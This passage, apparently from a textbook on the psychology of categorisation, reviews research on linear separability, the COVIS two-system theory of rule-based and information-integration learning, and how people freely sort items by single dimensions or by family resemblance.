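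People seem more inclined to add up features when they judge someone's character than when they classify objects. Someone who is lively, talkative, friendly and timid can still count as an extrovert, because three of the four traits fit and the timidity is easy to explain. With an object, one wrong feature can outweigh the rest. A tool that is easy to grasp, has a flat surface and weighs two pounds is no use as a hammer if it is five feet long.

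Wattenmaker and Schwertz (1993), in *Linear Separability as a Constraint on Information Integration*, compared how participants sort descriptions of people and descriptions of objects. Participants read eight descriptions, each listing four features, and sorted them into two groups of four. Half of the descriptions had three features typical of the category and one untypical, and the other half had the reverse. In the first experiment, participants sorted by the number of typical features 77% of the time for people and 35% of the time for objects. The difference was in the same direction in five more experiments, with categories such as cautious people, birds and cars, and ranged from 22 to 50 percentage points. Participants sorting objects said they relied on one feature, on an object they knew or on a combination of features, for instance accepting a heavy hammer if it was easy to hold.

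In a seventh experiment, 152 students were taught the categories through feedback. The items described either active and passive people or predators and prey, and the table gives the average number of errors.

| Structure | People | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| Separable | 16.24 | 30.79 |
| Non-separable | 28.70 | 24.03 |

Comparisons along each row are sound because only the content changes. Descriptions of people nearly halved the errors on the separable structure and made the non-separable one slightly harder, though the second effect was only just significant. Comparisons down the columns are less reliable because the non-separable categories here had more similarity within each category and less between categories, which gave them an advantage unrelated to separability.

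In *Domains and Knowledge Effects*, Wattenmaker (2000) describes a 1995 study of his that again found additive rules better suited to social categories than to objects. *Domains, Knowledge Structures, and Integration Strategies* likewise summarizes the earlier research as showing that decisions about people often fit linear separability and decisions about objects rarely do. Causal knowledge may have a similar effect. Waldmann and two colleagues (1995) argue that people's causal knowledge guides which category structures they learn easily, in ways that purely associative theories don't capture.

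### Categories people already have

Results for the categories in everyday language are mixed. Psychologists asked Flemish speakers to name members of pairs of related categories, such as birds and mammals, and to say which features each member has. They then placed the members on a map, with similar ones close together, and looked for a straight boundary between the two categories. Seven of the eight pairs of living things, including birds and mammals, were perfectly separable with only two dimensions, and the exception was fruits and vegetables. None of the five pairs of man-made things was perfectly separable in this first analysis, even with five dimensions, although most came close. In two dimensions, the best boundary between kitchen utensils and tableware put only 73% of the items on the correct side.

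When another group of people chose directly which of the two categories each item belonged to, vehicles and construction machines became separable in four dimensions, but the other man-made pairs still weren't. People use words like "tableware" without difficulty, so everyday concepts can't require a flat boundary. Birds and mammals are separable, but that doesn't show that people need a flat boundary, because animals that share an ancestry share many features and any reasonable map would keep the two groups apart.

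### What separability can still predict

The results rule out linear separability as a general limit on what people can learn. Nor can it rank concepts by difficulty on its own, because the non-separable structure was easier to learn than the separable one in the best-controlled test with small categories, and the two were equally hard in the best-controlled test with continuous dimensions.

Linear separability is still informative when we expect learners to add up the features. They are more likely to do so if every feature points towards a common theme, as traits do for extroversion, and perhaps also if the category has many members grouped around a clear centre. A person who adds up the features may sort most members correctly and get a good average score, but keep misclassifying the few exceptions that lie on the far side of the boundary.

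## Verbal rules and categories that resist description

People can learn to sort striped discs into two groups separated by a combination of stripe width and tilt, and can then sort new discs well, but they struggle to explain how they do it. Some psychologists believe that people learn such categories with a different mental system from the one they use for categories whose rule they can state. If so, a single scale of difficulty can't describe both kinds, because a change in teaching that helps people learn one may do nothing for the other. Other psychologists think the categories without a rule people can state are simply harder to learn.

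### Two tasks made from the same discs

The usual test items are striped discs like those in the previous section, which vary in bar width and tilt. *Multiple Systems of Perceptual Category Learning* (Ashby and Valentin, 2017) describes two tasks that use them. In the *rule-based* task, discs with narrow bars belong to one category and discs with wide bars to the other, and tilt is irrelevant. If we plot width against tilt and rotate the arrangement by 45 degrees, we get the *information-integration* task, in which the boundary runs diagonally and both dimensions matter. Rotation leaves the distances between discs unchanged, so a standard clustering program would do equally well on both tasks, but adults learn the rule-based one much faster.

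A rule-based category can involve two dimensions. "Narrow and steep" is rule-based because the learner can judge width and tilt separately, then join the two answers with "and". In the information-integration task, the learner has to combine the two measurements before deciding anything. This combination is hard to put into words because width and tilt have no common unit, so "more tilted than wide" means nothing. If the same diagonal boundary separated rectangles by height and width, anyone could state the rule as "taller than wide".

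Suppose we measure both dimensions on scales from 0 to 100. Category A centres on a width of 40 and a tilt of 60, and category B on a width of 60 and a tilt of 40. Within each category, the discs' width and tilt are uncorrelated and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 10. The centres are √(20² + 20²) = 28.3 units apart. The best boundary is the diagonal halfway between them, 14.1 units (1.41 standard deviations) from each centre, and it classifies 92% of the discs correctly. The best boundary based on width alone is 10 units (one standard deviation) from each centre, and it classifies 84% correctly.

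A score of 84% could therefore come from a learner who looks only at width, or from one who uses the diagonal boundary but presses the wrong key about one time in ten. The two strategies give the same answer for 87% of the discs, so only about 13 trials in 100 help distinguish them. A two-part verbal rule is even closer to the diagonal boundary. A learner who calls a disc A whenever its width is below 55.5 and its tilt is above 44.5 will be right 89% of the time, only three points short of the best possible score.

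### COVIS, a theory of two systems

Gregory Ashby and three colleagues published the leading two-system theory in 1998. They called it COVIS, for COmpetition between Verbal and Implicit Systems.

The *explicit* system works by testing hypotheses. The learner picks a simple rule, such as "steep bars are A", holds it in working memory and applies it. When feedback shows that the rule is failing, the learner has to choose another, shift attention to it, and remember which rules have already failed. The search ends when a rule works well enough or the learner gives up. Accuracy often jumps when the learner finds the right rule.

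The *procedural* system gradually links regions of the space of possible discs to a response, without using a rule. According to the theory, this learning happens in the tail of the caudate nucleus, a structure deep in the brain. Cells there stay active for a few seconds after a response. If feedback that the response was correct arrives in that time, a release of dopamine strengthens the link between the disc and the response. If the feedback arrives later, the activity has faded and the link isn't strengthened.

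According to Ashby and Valentin, both systems learn at the same time, but people start with a bias towards the explicit one and keep using it as long as its rules work.

This leads to three predictions. Delayed feedback should harm only information-integration learning. A second task that occupies working memory should harm mainly rule-based learning. And people should learn an information-integration category better if they start with the hardest examples, because simple rules fail on those immediately and the learner gives them up sooner. Psychologists call it a *dissociation* when a change affects one task but not the other. Researchers have reported all three results, though critics have challenged each of them.

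### Waiting for feedback

Maddox, Ashby and Bohil (2003), in *Delayed feedback effects on rule-based and information-integration category learning*, compared immediate feedback with delays of 2.5, 5 and 10 seconds. Delay lowered accuracy on the information-integration task but not on the rule-based task. Fitted models suggested that, with delayed feedback, more learners relied on rules that did not suit the information-integration task.

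Dunn, Newell and Kalish (2012), in *The Effect of Feedback Delay and Feedback Type on Perceptual Category Learning*, suspected that what people saw while waiting for feedback might matter as much as the length of the wait. In their first experiment, 130 students sorted striped patches into four categories, then looked at another, randomly chosen striped patch for either half a second or five seconds before getting feedback. As COVIS predicts, the longer wait hurt information-integration learning far more than rule-based learning. The second experiment, with 80 students, kept the same waits but replaced the random patch with a fixed cross-hatched pattern. This time the longer wait did not hurt information-integration learning more than rule-based learning.

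Dunn and colleagues had expected delayed feedback to do selective harm only when people saw a similar patch during the delay, because looking at one disturbs the memory of the patch just classified. COVIS attributes the harm to the passing of time, so the picture shown during the delay shouldn't matter. The second experiment had fewer participants and could have missed a small effect, but the fourth, which also told people the correct category after a mistake, again found no selective harm with the cross-hatching. A Chinese study from 2021, *反馈延迟对信息整合类别学习的影响* ("The effect of feedback delay on information-integration category learning"), likewise found that the harm depends on how precisely people represent the item.

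Delayed feedback also hurts rule-based learning when the task puts a heavy demand on working memory, as Ell, Ing and Maddox (2009) found in *Criterial Noise Effects on Rule-Based Category Learning*. According to Dunn and colleagues, this happened when people had to divide a single dimension into three categories and so had to remember more than one cut-off.

### Feedback after every sixth answer

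In another design, learners answer six times before getting any feedback. They then hear one tone for each correct answer, followed by one for each mistake. Smith, Boomer and colleagues reported in *Deferred feedback sharply dissociates implicit and explicit category learning* that deferring feedback this way eliminated information-integration learning but left rule-based learning intact. They considered this among the strongest dissociations in the field.

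Grouping the tones delays the feedback and also hides which answers were wrong. Someone testing the rule "large rectangles are B" who hears six tones for correct answers knows to keep it. But someone trying to learn where individual items belong, by whatever mental process, finds out only that, say, two of the last six answers were wrong.

In 2019 Mike Le Pelley, Ben Newell and Robert Nosofsky added a rule that uses two dimensions but that COVIS still assigns to the explicit system. The rule was "short, upright lines belong in A, and the rest in B". Deferring the feedback harmed learning of this rule as much as it harmed information-integration learning, and more than it harmed learning of a one-dimensional rule. The researchers concluded that the original contrast had compared an easy task with a harder one.

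They had also changed the items, from rectangles filled with dots to plain lines. Edmunds, Carpenter and colleagues (2025) tested the missing combinations in *The effect of deferring feedback on rule-based and information-integration category learning*. The rectangles varied in size and dot density, and the lines varied in length and orientation. The table gives average accuracy over the last 100 of 600 trials, excluding people who scored below 60% on those 100 trials.

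| Items | Category | Immediate feedback | Deferred feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dots | One-dimension rule | 85% | 84% |
| Dots | Information-integration | 82% | 71% |
| Lines | Two-part rule and information-integration, averaged together | 82% | 71% |
| Lines, second experiment | Two-part rule | 82% | 74% |
| Dots | Two-part rule | 76% | 72% |
| Dots | Information-integration | 84% | 70% |
| Dots, repeated | Two-part rule | 75% | 72% |
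| Dots, repeated | Information-integration | 82% | 70% |

With lines, deferral hurt learning of both kinds of two-dimensional category equally, as in the 2019 study. With dots, it hurt information-integration learning more than learning of the two-part rule, and a direct replication found the same. Neither side had predicted that the result would depend on the type of item.

The results with dots support COVIS less than they appear to. People learning the two-part rule averaged only 75% or 76% even with immediate feedback, so deferring feedback had less room to lower their scores. Edmunds and her colleagues suggest that the dot patterns may have encouraged people to judge by one dimension, though they add that this should then have protected the information-integration learners. In the first of the two dot experiments with the two-part rule, 11 of the 20 people given information-integration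 categories and deferred feedback scored below 60% and were excluded from the analysis, leaving nine. The repeat is better evidence because only three of 24 were excluded.

### When a dissociation needs only one system

Even a reliable dissociation may not require two systems. Suppose practice raises rule-based accuracy from 90% to 91%, where learners are already near their ceiling, and information-integration accuracy from 60% to 80%. Anything that cancels the benefit of that practice will lower rule-based accuracy by one point and information-integration accuracy by twenty. This looks like selective damage to information-integration learning, even though both groups may be learning in the same way.

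*State-trace analysis* is a method for telling the two possibilities apart. Researchers plot each experimental condition as a point, with rule-based accuracy on one axis and information-integration accuracy on the other. If a single underlying quantity, such as the amount learned, drives both scores, the points will fall on one rising curve, which need not be straight. The points do not fit such a curve if one condition has a higher rule-based score than another but a lower information-integration score, and the differences are larger than chance would produce.

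Dunn and colleagues applied the method to an experiment in which people learned categories by pressing two keys and then had to swap the keys. Swapping hurt information-integration performance more, as COVIS predicts for a system that learns to link a stimulus to a particular response, but the points were consistent with a single curve (*p* = .23). In their own experiment with the striped patch as filler, the points did not fit a single curve (*p* = .039), which indicates more than one underlying quantity. The method can therefore produce evidence that favours COVIS. But those quantities need not be the two systems of COVIS, since replacing the patch was enough to remove the effect.

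### Keeping the learner busy

A second task during training should interfere with the explicit system, which needs working memory, but not with the procedural system. In 2001 Elliott Waldron and Ashby had people learn categories while keeping track of two digits that differed in value and in printed size. The extra task slowed learning much more when one dimension determined the category than when three did, even though the three-dimension category was harder to learn without it. Differences in difficulty alone don't easily explain this result.

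Nosofsky and John Kruschke replied in 2002 that ALCOVE, the single-system exemplar model described earlier, can produce the same result if the second task interferes with learning where to attend. The earlier calculation for the eight cards shows why this would hurt learning of the simpler category. With attention spread evenly, the exemplar model scored 77% on Type I and 72% on Type IV. Moving all the attention to the one relevant dimension raises the Type I score to 97%, but no shift of attention improves the Type IV score. In this model, a distraction that stops people from shifting their attention therefore lowers only their Type I scores.

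Dagmar Zeithamova and Todd Maddox found a similar dissociation in 2006, in which a working memory load impaired rule-based learning but had little effect on information-integration learning. Newell, Dunn and Kalish reanalysed this kind of evidence in 2010 and found that the data fitted COVIS when they included everyone, but the evidence for two systems disappeared when they excluded people who had never learned the categories. A few extra people guessing in one condition can lower its average even if those who do learn are unaffected. But excluding them can also mislead, since a heavy memory load may be what stopped them from learning.

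In a related experiment, Maddox, Ashby and colleagues (2004), in *Disrupting feedback processing interferes with rule-based but not information-integration category learning*, had people scan their memory for an item either right after the feedback on each trial or 2.5 seconds later. Scanning right away hurt the rule-based learners. Roger Stanton and Nosofsky reproduced this in 2007 with discs that varied on two dimensions, then used items that varied on four, one of which still determined the category. Dunn and colleagues show that when the rule-based results from the four-dimensional items replace the earlier ones, all the points fall on a single curve. The new rule was as easy to state as the old one, so COVIS doesn't explain the change.

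### Hard examples first

The training-order result has held up least well. Brian Spiering and Ashby reported in 2008 that people learned a diagonal boundary better if they began with the hard discs, the ones closest to it. In their design, a rule based on one dimension classifies all the easy discs correctly, but only 80% of the medium ones and 60% of the hard ones, so people who started with easy discs would have had no reason to drop such a rule. The hard-first group was about 14 percentage points ahead on the medium discs and 15 points ahead in a final block that mixed all the discs.

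Edmunds, Wills and Milton (2017), in *Initial training with difficult items does not facilitate category learning*, tried to find the same advantage in four experiments, with 176 students in all. In each experiment, people who had started with the hard items did no better on the test straight after the first block of training. The results were between 11 and 20 times more likely if there was no effect than if there was an effect of about the original size. Only the last experiment ran the full original sequence of four blocks. In its final block the hard-first group was about five points ahead, but this result was inconclusive, and that group had just finished practising the easy discs.

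The original feedback may have been part of the problem, because a harsh, higher-pitched tone meant "wrong" and a lower one meant "right", the reverse of the usual convention. In the first replication, three people in the easy-first group scored below 15%. That is far worse than guessing, so they had evidently learned the categories but reversed the answers. With them included, the hard-first group did better, as in 2008, but the difference was not significant. It isn't clear whether the original study had excluded such participants.

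### Reading a strategy from the answers

Many COVIS studies also try to identify each learner's strategy, using *decision-bound modelling*. Researchers take a block of answers, often the last 100, and look for the straight line that best divides the discs the person called A from those the person called B. They fit one line that must be vertical or horizontal and another that can have any slope. The second line always fits at least as well, so they penalise it for its extra parameter. If it still scores better, they conclude that the person was responding procedurally.

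In the calculation with the two bell curves, few discs distinguish a width rule from the diagonal boundary. A researcher who never fits two-part rules could also easily mistake one for the diagonal. When Chris Donkin and colleagues added more kinds of rule to the candidates in 2015, the share of people classified as implicit learners dropped substantially.

Edmunds, Wills and Milton add in *Structure-based dissociations provide agnostic evidence to the multiple systems debate* that the task itself biases the result. In simulations, the method tends to find rules in rule-based tasks and diagonal boundaries in information-integration tasks, whatever the simulated learner was doing. For example, the easy discs in the training-order experiments lie so far from the boundary that a vertical line and a diagonal one sort them equally well, and the method chooses the vertical one because it has fewer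 parameters. This bias affects the whole literature, because a dissociation is evidence about a system only if people were using that system. It also weakens the earlier finding that delayed feedback makes people fall back on rules.

In three of their four training-order experiments, Edmunds and her colleagues asked participants to write instructions that would let another person copy their answers exactly. Models with a diagonal boundary usually fitted the answers best, but nearly everyone described a rule. The most common kind was complicated, such as sorting by tilt and using the number of bars for discs near 45 degrees. Nobody mentioned going by gut feeling, and nobody wrote anything like "longer than it was upright". Participants may have made up these descriptions afterwards, and an implicit process could have produced their answers. Still, the descriptions are the only direct evidence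 of what participants thought they were doing, and they don't support the idea that information-integration learners can't describe how they sort.

### Other animals

Ashby and his colleagues don't accept that the information-integration task is simply harder than the rule-based one. Their best evidence comes from animals. Ashby and Valentin report that pigeons learn both tasks at the same rate. If the information-integration task were harder in itself, pigeons, a cognitively simpler species, should struggle with it at least as much as people do. Macaques and capuchin monkeys, like people, do better on the rule-based task.

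The pigeon results rule out the version of the difficulty argument in which one structure is harder for every possible learner. They don't rule out a single system that has learned where to attend. Such a system would benefit when a category has only one relevant dimension, but an animal that can't direct its attention in the same way would not. Ashby and Valentin speculate that the explicit system's contribution is selective attention, since monkeys have the advantage without having language. If so, the two theories differ less than the argument about them suggests.

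Researchers still disagree about whether category learning relies on one system or several. Smith, Zakrzewski and colleagues reviewed the animal evidence and concluded that "Categorization's great debate is ending" in favour of multiple systems. Ashby (2026), in *Supervisory control of declarative and procedural responding*, calls the evidence for multiple systems overwhelming and says no single-system account explains all of it. Edmunds and colleagues call the same evidence ambiguous at best.

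Ashby does think that COVIS is wrong about how people switch between systems. He discusses two experiments, with ten participants in total, in which the categories overlapped so much that the best possible score was 69% and the best one-dimension rule reached only 56%. About seven participants were apparently still using a one-dimension rule at the end of training. No existing model, COVIS included, passed all three of his tests. The new versions that did pass include a penalty for switching, and assume that people give up their rule only when it does badly and the procedural system is already doing reasonably well. The sample is small, and the classification of strategies depends on the disputed method. But the best rule scored so poorly that these people had little to gain from keeping it.

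### If there is only one system

Whichever theory is right, people learn categories that depend on one dimension more easily than categories that need two (Sanborn, Heller and colleagues, 2021, *REFRESH*). The advantage appears even when the two-dimension categories are further apart, so separation between the groups doesn't explain it. It reverses with integral dimensions such as hue and saturation, which are hard to pick out separately. The number of relevant dimensions therefore predicts difficulty only if we count dimensions that learners can pick out.

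Being able to state the rule seems to matter less for learning by trial and error than COVIS predicts. In the 2025 experiments, lines with a two-part rule were no easier to learn than lines with a diagonal boundary (average scores were 78% and 77%). With dots and immediate feedback, people scored lower on the category they could have put into words (76% against 84%, and 75% against 82% in the repeat). The comparison is imperfect because a one-dimension rule works better on some of these structures than on others. Still, the results don't support ranking every category people can describe as easier than every category they can't.

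A rule that can be stated helps more when someone who already knows it can tell the learner. If someone had told the participants in these experiments that short, upright lines belonged to A, they could have skipped most of the 600 trials, although they would still have had to learn the cutoff for "short". A category with a diagonal boundary can't be taught this way unless someone finds a simple description of it, such as "taller than wide" for rectangles.

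### How to sex a chick

Biederman and Shiffrar found a description of this kind for chick sexing, a skill reputed to be impossible to explain. Specialists at hatcheries separate male chicks from female ones on the day they hatch by inspecting a small area under the tail. The differences are subtle, and people in the trade believed that learning to see them took years of practice.

In *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (1987), Irving Biederman and Margaret Shiffrar interviewed and observed an expert who had sexed some 55 million chicks over 50 years. They concluded that much of the information was in a single small structure, which tends to bulge outwards in males and to be flat or hollow in females. They then showed 18 photographs to people with no experience, told them where to look and what the two shapes meant, and showed them the photographs again in a different order.

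The novices' accuracy rose from slightly above chance to about that of professionals who judged the same pictures. The novices also came to find the same pictures difficult as the professionals did. The correlation between the two groups' accuracy on each picture rose from 0.21 to 0.82, which suggests that the instructions had directed the novices to much the same information that the professionals used.

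Judging photographs is different from doing the job. A professional has to open up a live chick with the fingers, find the structure and decide within moments. The set of pictures also deliberately included rare and difficult cases. The novices had learned to judge still images, and nobody tested whether they could do the same with live chicks at a hatchery.

Before the instructions, novices had no usable description of the category. The instructions gave them a rule about one shape, which they hadn't known to look for. Experts' inability to state a rule is therefore weak evidence that no short rule exists. The same caution applies to radiologists, who resemble the hatchery specialists in this respect. Ashby and Valentin note that they can only partly explain how they recognise a tumour. It also applies to machine concepts for which people have no word. For some categories, people may never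 find a rule they can state. Bar width and tilt were already easy to name, but naming them did not make the diagonal boundary between the striped discs any easier to describe.

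## How people sort objects when nobody tells them the categories

In nearly all the experiments described so far, the experimenters chose the categories in advance and taught them through feedback or instructions. People also group things on their own, for example when they arrange a bookshelf. Psychologists study this with *free classification*, in which they ask people to divide a set of items in whatever way seems natural and give no feedback. No grouping counts as a mistake, so the results show which groupings people prefer, but not which ones they could learn.

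### Ten cartoon animals

Medin, Wattenmaker and Hampson (1987), in *Family Resemblance, Conceptual Cohesiveness, and Category Construction*, set out to show that people naturally form family resemblance categories. They drew ten cartoon animals that differed in head shape, number of legs, body markings and tail length. Each animal appears in the table as four digits, one for each of these features in that order. A 1 means a round head, four legs, stripes or a long tail, and a 0 means an angular head, eight legs, spots or a short tail.

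| | Family resemblance grouping | Grouping by head shape |
|---|---|---|
| First group | 1111, 1110, 1101, 1011, 0111 | 1111, 1110, 1101, 1011, 1000 |
| Second group | 0000, 0001, 0010, 0100, 1000 | 0000, 0001, 0010, 0100, 0111 |

Each group in the family resemblance grouping has a prototype (1111 or 0000), and every other animal shares three of its four features with its group's prototype. Swapping just two animals, 0111 and 1000, produces the grouping by head shape. But the swap makes the groups less coherent. In the family resemblance grouping, two animals from the same group differ in 1.6 features on average, and two from different groups differ in 2.72. In the grouping by head shape, these averages are 1.8 and 2.56. Anyone who weighted all four features equally and wanted similar animals together would therefore choose the family resemblance grouping.

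The students had to make two equal groups in "a way that seems natural or sensible" and then write down how they had done it. Ten animals can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways. Only four of those splits are based on a single feature, yet every student chose one of the four.

### The bias survives most changes

Medin and his colleagues ran several more experiments to try to stop people from sorting by a single dimension. They added antennae and a smile, so that the animals varied on six dimensions and the family resemblance grouping had a larger advantage. Nineteen of 20 people still used one dimension, most often head shape. When they gave every animal its own version of each feature, so that no two long tails looked the same, and told people to use all the features, everyone still used one dimension.

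Next they told 50 people that the animals came from two genetically related groups, and asked them to think about how each feature might help an animal survive. For 20 of these people, they also labelled the two prototypes as the "best adapted" top dweller and bottom dweller of a pond-like habitat. Forty-nine of the 50 sorted by a single dimension. Many wrote about the survival value of several features, but they seem to have picked one feature and then justified the result with the others.

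The task might have encouraged people to sort by one dimension. Every dimension had exactly two values, and each value appeared on exactly five animals, so sorting by any dimension gave two equal groups. A fourth experiment used 12 animals with three possible values on each dimension, so the values on a single dimension no longer divided the animals into two groups of six. Fourteen of 41 people still sorted by one dimension. Some put the short tails in one group and the long tails in the other, then divided the medium tails by eye, using tiny accidental differences in the drawings.

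Another possible explanation is that one dimension stood out more than the rest. Shiro Imai and Wendell Garner had dealt with this objection in the 1960s by measuring how similar their items looked before asking anyone to sort them. One set had four items, with values on two dimensions of (1,2), (1,3), (2,1) and (3,1). Sorting by overall similarity would put the first two together and the last two together, but people preferred to make three groups based on the items' values on one dimension.

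These results are puzzling because everyday categories don't look as if people made them by sorting objects along one dimension. Typical birds share many properties with other birds, and Rosch and Mervis found that typical members also share few properties with members of contrasting categories. Rosch expected that "potential prototypes will tend to become centers of categories in free sorting", but according to *A Two-Stage Model of Category Construction*, very few experiments had checked this. If people made the categories in their language, and they prefer to group objects by one dimension, we need to explain how family resemblance categories arose.

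### Features that belong together

Medin and his colleagues suspected that there was no reason for the cartoon animals' features to go together. A bird's features are connected, since hollow bones and wings help it fly, and flying lets it nest in trees, but a cartoon animal's round head has nothing to do with its striped body.

The first test used descriptions of patients who each had five symptoms. One symptom divided the patients into two equal groups. The other four formed two pairs, and because the symptoms in a pair always occurred together, each pair also divided the patients equally. The link between symptoms was easy to explain in one pair, such as dizziness and earache, but not in the other, such as sore throat and skin rash. Of 38 people, 21 sorted by the pair with the obvious link, seven by the other pair and four by the single symptom. With descriptions of animals, the corresponding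 numbers were 16, five and two out of 24. Few people used the single symptom even though it was the simplest basis for sorting, so laziness alone can't explain why people sort by one dimension.

The researchers then returned to family resemblance. All the descriptions of people had the same structure as the ten cartoon animals. The flying animals varied on five dimensions. The table shows how many people produced each kind of grouping.

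| Items | Hint about the groups | Family resemblance | One dimension | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with unrelated traits, such as careless and affectionate | None | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| The same | Spies and truckstop waitresses | 4 | 10 | 5 |
| People with traits linked to introversion or extroversion | None | 3 | 7 | 2 |
| The same | Five introverts and five extroverts | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| Introvert and extrovert traits, in different words for most people | None | 10 | 0 | 4 |
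| Cartoon animals with some bird-like features | Half of them can fly | 9 | 14 | 1 |

A theme made family resemblance groupings common for the first time. The groups are small, and a label helps little when it doesn't fit the features well, as with the spies and waitresses. In the row with varied wording, the words may also have discouraged people from sorting by one dimension, because "outgoing", "vigorous" and "friendly" don't look like values of one feature. But when the traits were unrelated, varied wording had produced no family resemblance groupings, so the theme must have mattered.

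Other researchers have found the same effect of knowledge. Murphy and Spalding (1995) report that people who could connect the features through a theme learned the experimenter's categories much more easily, and that this knowledge also greatly changed the categories people formed without feedback. In *Effects of Background Knowledge on Family Resemblance Sorting*, people who knew the prototypes beforehand made more family resemblance groupings. In contrast, the labelled prototypes of the pond animals had no effect.

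Medin and his colleagues concluded that family resemblances may result from an underlying cause that people already believe in. On this account, people group birds using an idea of what makes something a bird, not by adding up features. That idea leads them to expect feathers, beaks and nests. The account applies less easily to categories that nobody has a theory about.

### Comparing each item with two standards

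How people sort depends on the procedure as well as on what they are sorting. In 1995 Glenn Regehr and Lee Brooks replaced the spread of cards with a task now called *match-to-standards*. A prototype of each of two categories stays in view, and people place the remaining items, one at a time, with one prototype or the other. Wills, Milton and colleagues, in *Is Overall Similarity Classification Less Effortful Than Single-Dimension Classification?*, explain that Regehr and Brooks designed the task to produce more sorting by overall similarity, which is roughly what other researchers call family resemblance sorting.

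*Processes of Overall Similarity Sorting in Free Classification* (Milton, Longmore and Wills, 2008) used this task with simple butterfly-like figures that had the same ten-item structure as the cartoon animals. People first matched identical pairs of cards, which made sure they had noticed every feature. They then sorted the cards face down so that they could not revise earlier choices. Given up to 15 minutes, seven of 12 people sorted by overall similarity and five by one dimension.

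That is a large change from 1987, when everyone sorted by a single dimension, but the experiments differ in several ways. People could no longer look over all the items for a feature that divided them neatly, and the groups no longer had to be equal in size. The experimenters had also already chosen the number of groups and a good example of each. Milton and his colleagues concede that this is not free sorting in the strictest sense. The result shows that people readily extend two given prototypes by overall similarity, but it doesn't show that they would invent categories that way.

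### Does overall similarity take effort?

Many psychologists have thought that sorting by overall similarity is effortless. An influential 1978 paper by Brooks distinguished *analytic* categorisation, in which people pick out and test particular features, from *nonanalytic* categorisation, in which they respond to the whole item. If responding to the whole item is effortless, hurried or distracted people should fall back on overall similarity. On the opposite view, people compare features one by one and count which category shares more of them with the item, so hurried or distracted people should settle for a single feature.

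In the match-to-standards task, people were more likely to sort by a single feature when they had little time or had to remember something else. When Milton and his colleagues gave people 30 seconds to sort the whole set of butterflies, only one of 12 sorted by overall similarity. In a second experiment, each person sorted a set of boat drawings 12 times, with each drawing shown on a screen for about one second or about four. People who saw each boat for four seconds sorted by overall similarity in 58% of their sorts, against 18% for those who saw it for one second. In a third experiment, having to remember six spoken digits while judging each boat cut overall similarity sorting from 46% to 17% and raised single-feature sorting from 45% to 72%.

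Wills and colleagues found the same effect of mental load in three more experiments, even after they changed the distracting task and the time pressure. People who sorted by overall similarity from the start had larger working memory capacities than those who began by sorting on one dimension. People also sorted by overall similarity more when they were told to respond meticulously.

The main evidence for the effortless view came from a different task, in which people see three items and choose the two that go together best. Items A and B are identical on one dimension and far apart on the other, while B and C are close on both dimensions but identical on neither. In 1983 Thomas Ward found that people chose B and C more often under time pressure, and researchers took this to mean that they were relying more on overall similarity.

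Wills and his colleagues argue that this task can't settle the question. The dimension on which A and B match changes unpredictably from trial to trial, so a person who always pairs A with B has to check both dimensions every time. Pairing A with B therefore takes at least as much information as pairing B with C. The scoring is also ambiguous, because someone who looks only at the dimension on which A and B are far apart will pair B with C and be counted as responding to overall similarity.

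Milton and colleagues suggested that both results could be right because the way people sort depends on how long they see an item. On their account, people given a tiny fraction of a second notice only the most obvious feature. With slightly longer, they see the item as an undivided whole. With more time they begin to separate its features and use one, and eventually they have time to count them all. Sorting by overall similarity should therefore rise, fall and rise again as viewing time increases, and it did in an experiment with viewing times of 64, 256, 384 and 640 milliseconds. The researchers made this unusual prediction before collecting the data, which counts in its favour. But each group had only 14 people, the first rise was not quite significant (*p* = .07), and the account combines three theories, each explaining a different part of the curve.

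In the three-item task, with 150 people, overall similarity responses also rose and then fell as viewing time increased, but they did not rise again. Milton and his colleagues had expected this because people with plenty of time can see that two of the items match exactly, and may find an exact match more convincing than a rough resemblance.

Fraser Milton and Andy Wills found in 2004 that people sorted by overall similarity more often when an item's features were physically separate than when they formed one compact figure. If people were relying on an unanalysed impression, a compact figure should have helped. They may instead have been counting features, which is easier when the features are separate. Earlier researchers had found the reverse, that blended dimensions encourage sorting by overall similarity, so the effect of layout probably depends on whether people can pick out the features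 at all.

Evidence for the effortless view also came from people who learned categories by accident. In 1984 Deborah Kemler Nelson reported that adults who saw labelled items without being told to learn the categories later relied on overall similarity more than adults who had tried to learn them. Inkster, Milton and Wills (2014) repeated the experiment and, using her method of analysis, got the same result. But when they fitted models to the answers instead, they found that people rarely used overall similarity, and that accidental learning mostly led them to rely on a single feature that was not the best one.

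Evidence from brain imaging and animals doesn't settle the question either. Wills and his colleagues cite two imaging studies, one that found more frontal lobe activity when people sorted by one dimension and one that found more when they sorted by overall similarity. Monkeys favoured overall similarity on a task where adult humans favoured a single feature, but a comparison of pigeons, squirrels and humans found no difference. Lea and Wills (2008), in *Use of multiple dimensions in learned discriminations*, point out that animals often discriminate by one dominant dimension. Sorting by a single dimension therefore doesn't show that a person has put a rule into words.

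On balance, the effortful account better fits the results from the match-to-standards task, which compares the two strategies most directly. Very fast judgments may be an exception.

### Two stages, or the simplest description

Neither account of effort explains how people choose the groups. *A Two-stage Categorization Model of Family Resemblance Sorting* (Ahn and Medin, 1989) proposed that people first look for a feature that could define a category and use it to form initial groups. They then add any leftover items to the group they resemble more.

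For the ten cartoon animals, the model predicts a one-dimension grouping, because sorting by head shape in the first stage leaves no animals unsorted. The 12 animals with three values per dimension are a better test. Suppose we sort them by the first dimension, putting the four animals with value 1 in one group and the four with value 3 in the other. The four with value 2 remain unsorted. If each joins the group it resembles more, the result is exactly the family resemblance grouping. The model can therefore explain how people who strongly prefer to sort by single features might still end up with family resemblance categories.

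People's descriptions of how they sorted support the first stage more than the second. Most began with one dimension, but they usually dealt with the leftover objects by adding another feature, as in "four legs, or eight legs and a square head". Only eight of the 41 people produced the family resemblance grouping, and only one of those eight described relying on resemblance. In a follow-up with cartoon men, four of 18 people produced the grouping, and none described using resemblance. These descriptions might be rationalisations, but they fit the other groupings that people made.

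Emmanuel Pothos, Nick Chater and their colleagues base their models on simplicity instead. The models treat a grouping as a claim that any two items in the same group are more alike than any two items in different groups. A good grouping makes this true for most pairs, so it gives a short description of how similar the items are. This is related to measuring a rule by its length, but the description covers similarities between items and doesn't involve a logical formula.

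Splitting the ten animals into two groups of five gives 20 pairs within the groups and 25 pairs across them. Comparing each within-group pair with each across-group pair makes 20 × 25 = 500 comparisons. With the family resemblance grouping, the within-group pair is more alike in 356 comparisons and tied in the other 144. With the grouping by head shape, it is more alike in 280, less alike in 52, and tied in 168. The family resemblance grouping is clearly the better description when all four dimensions count equally, but people reject it.

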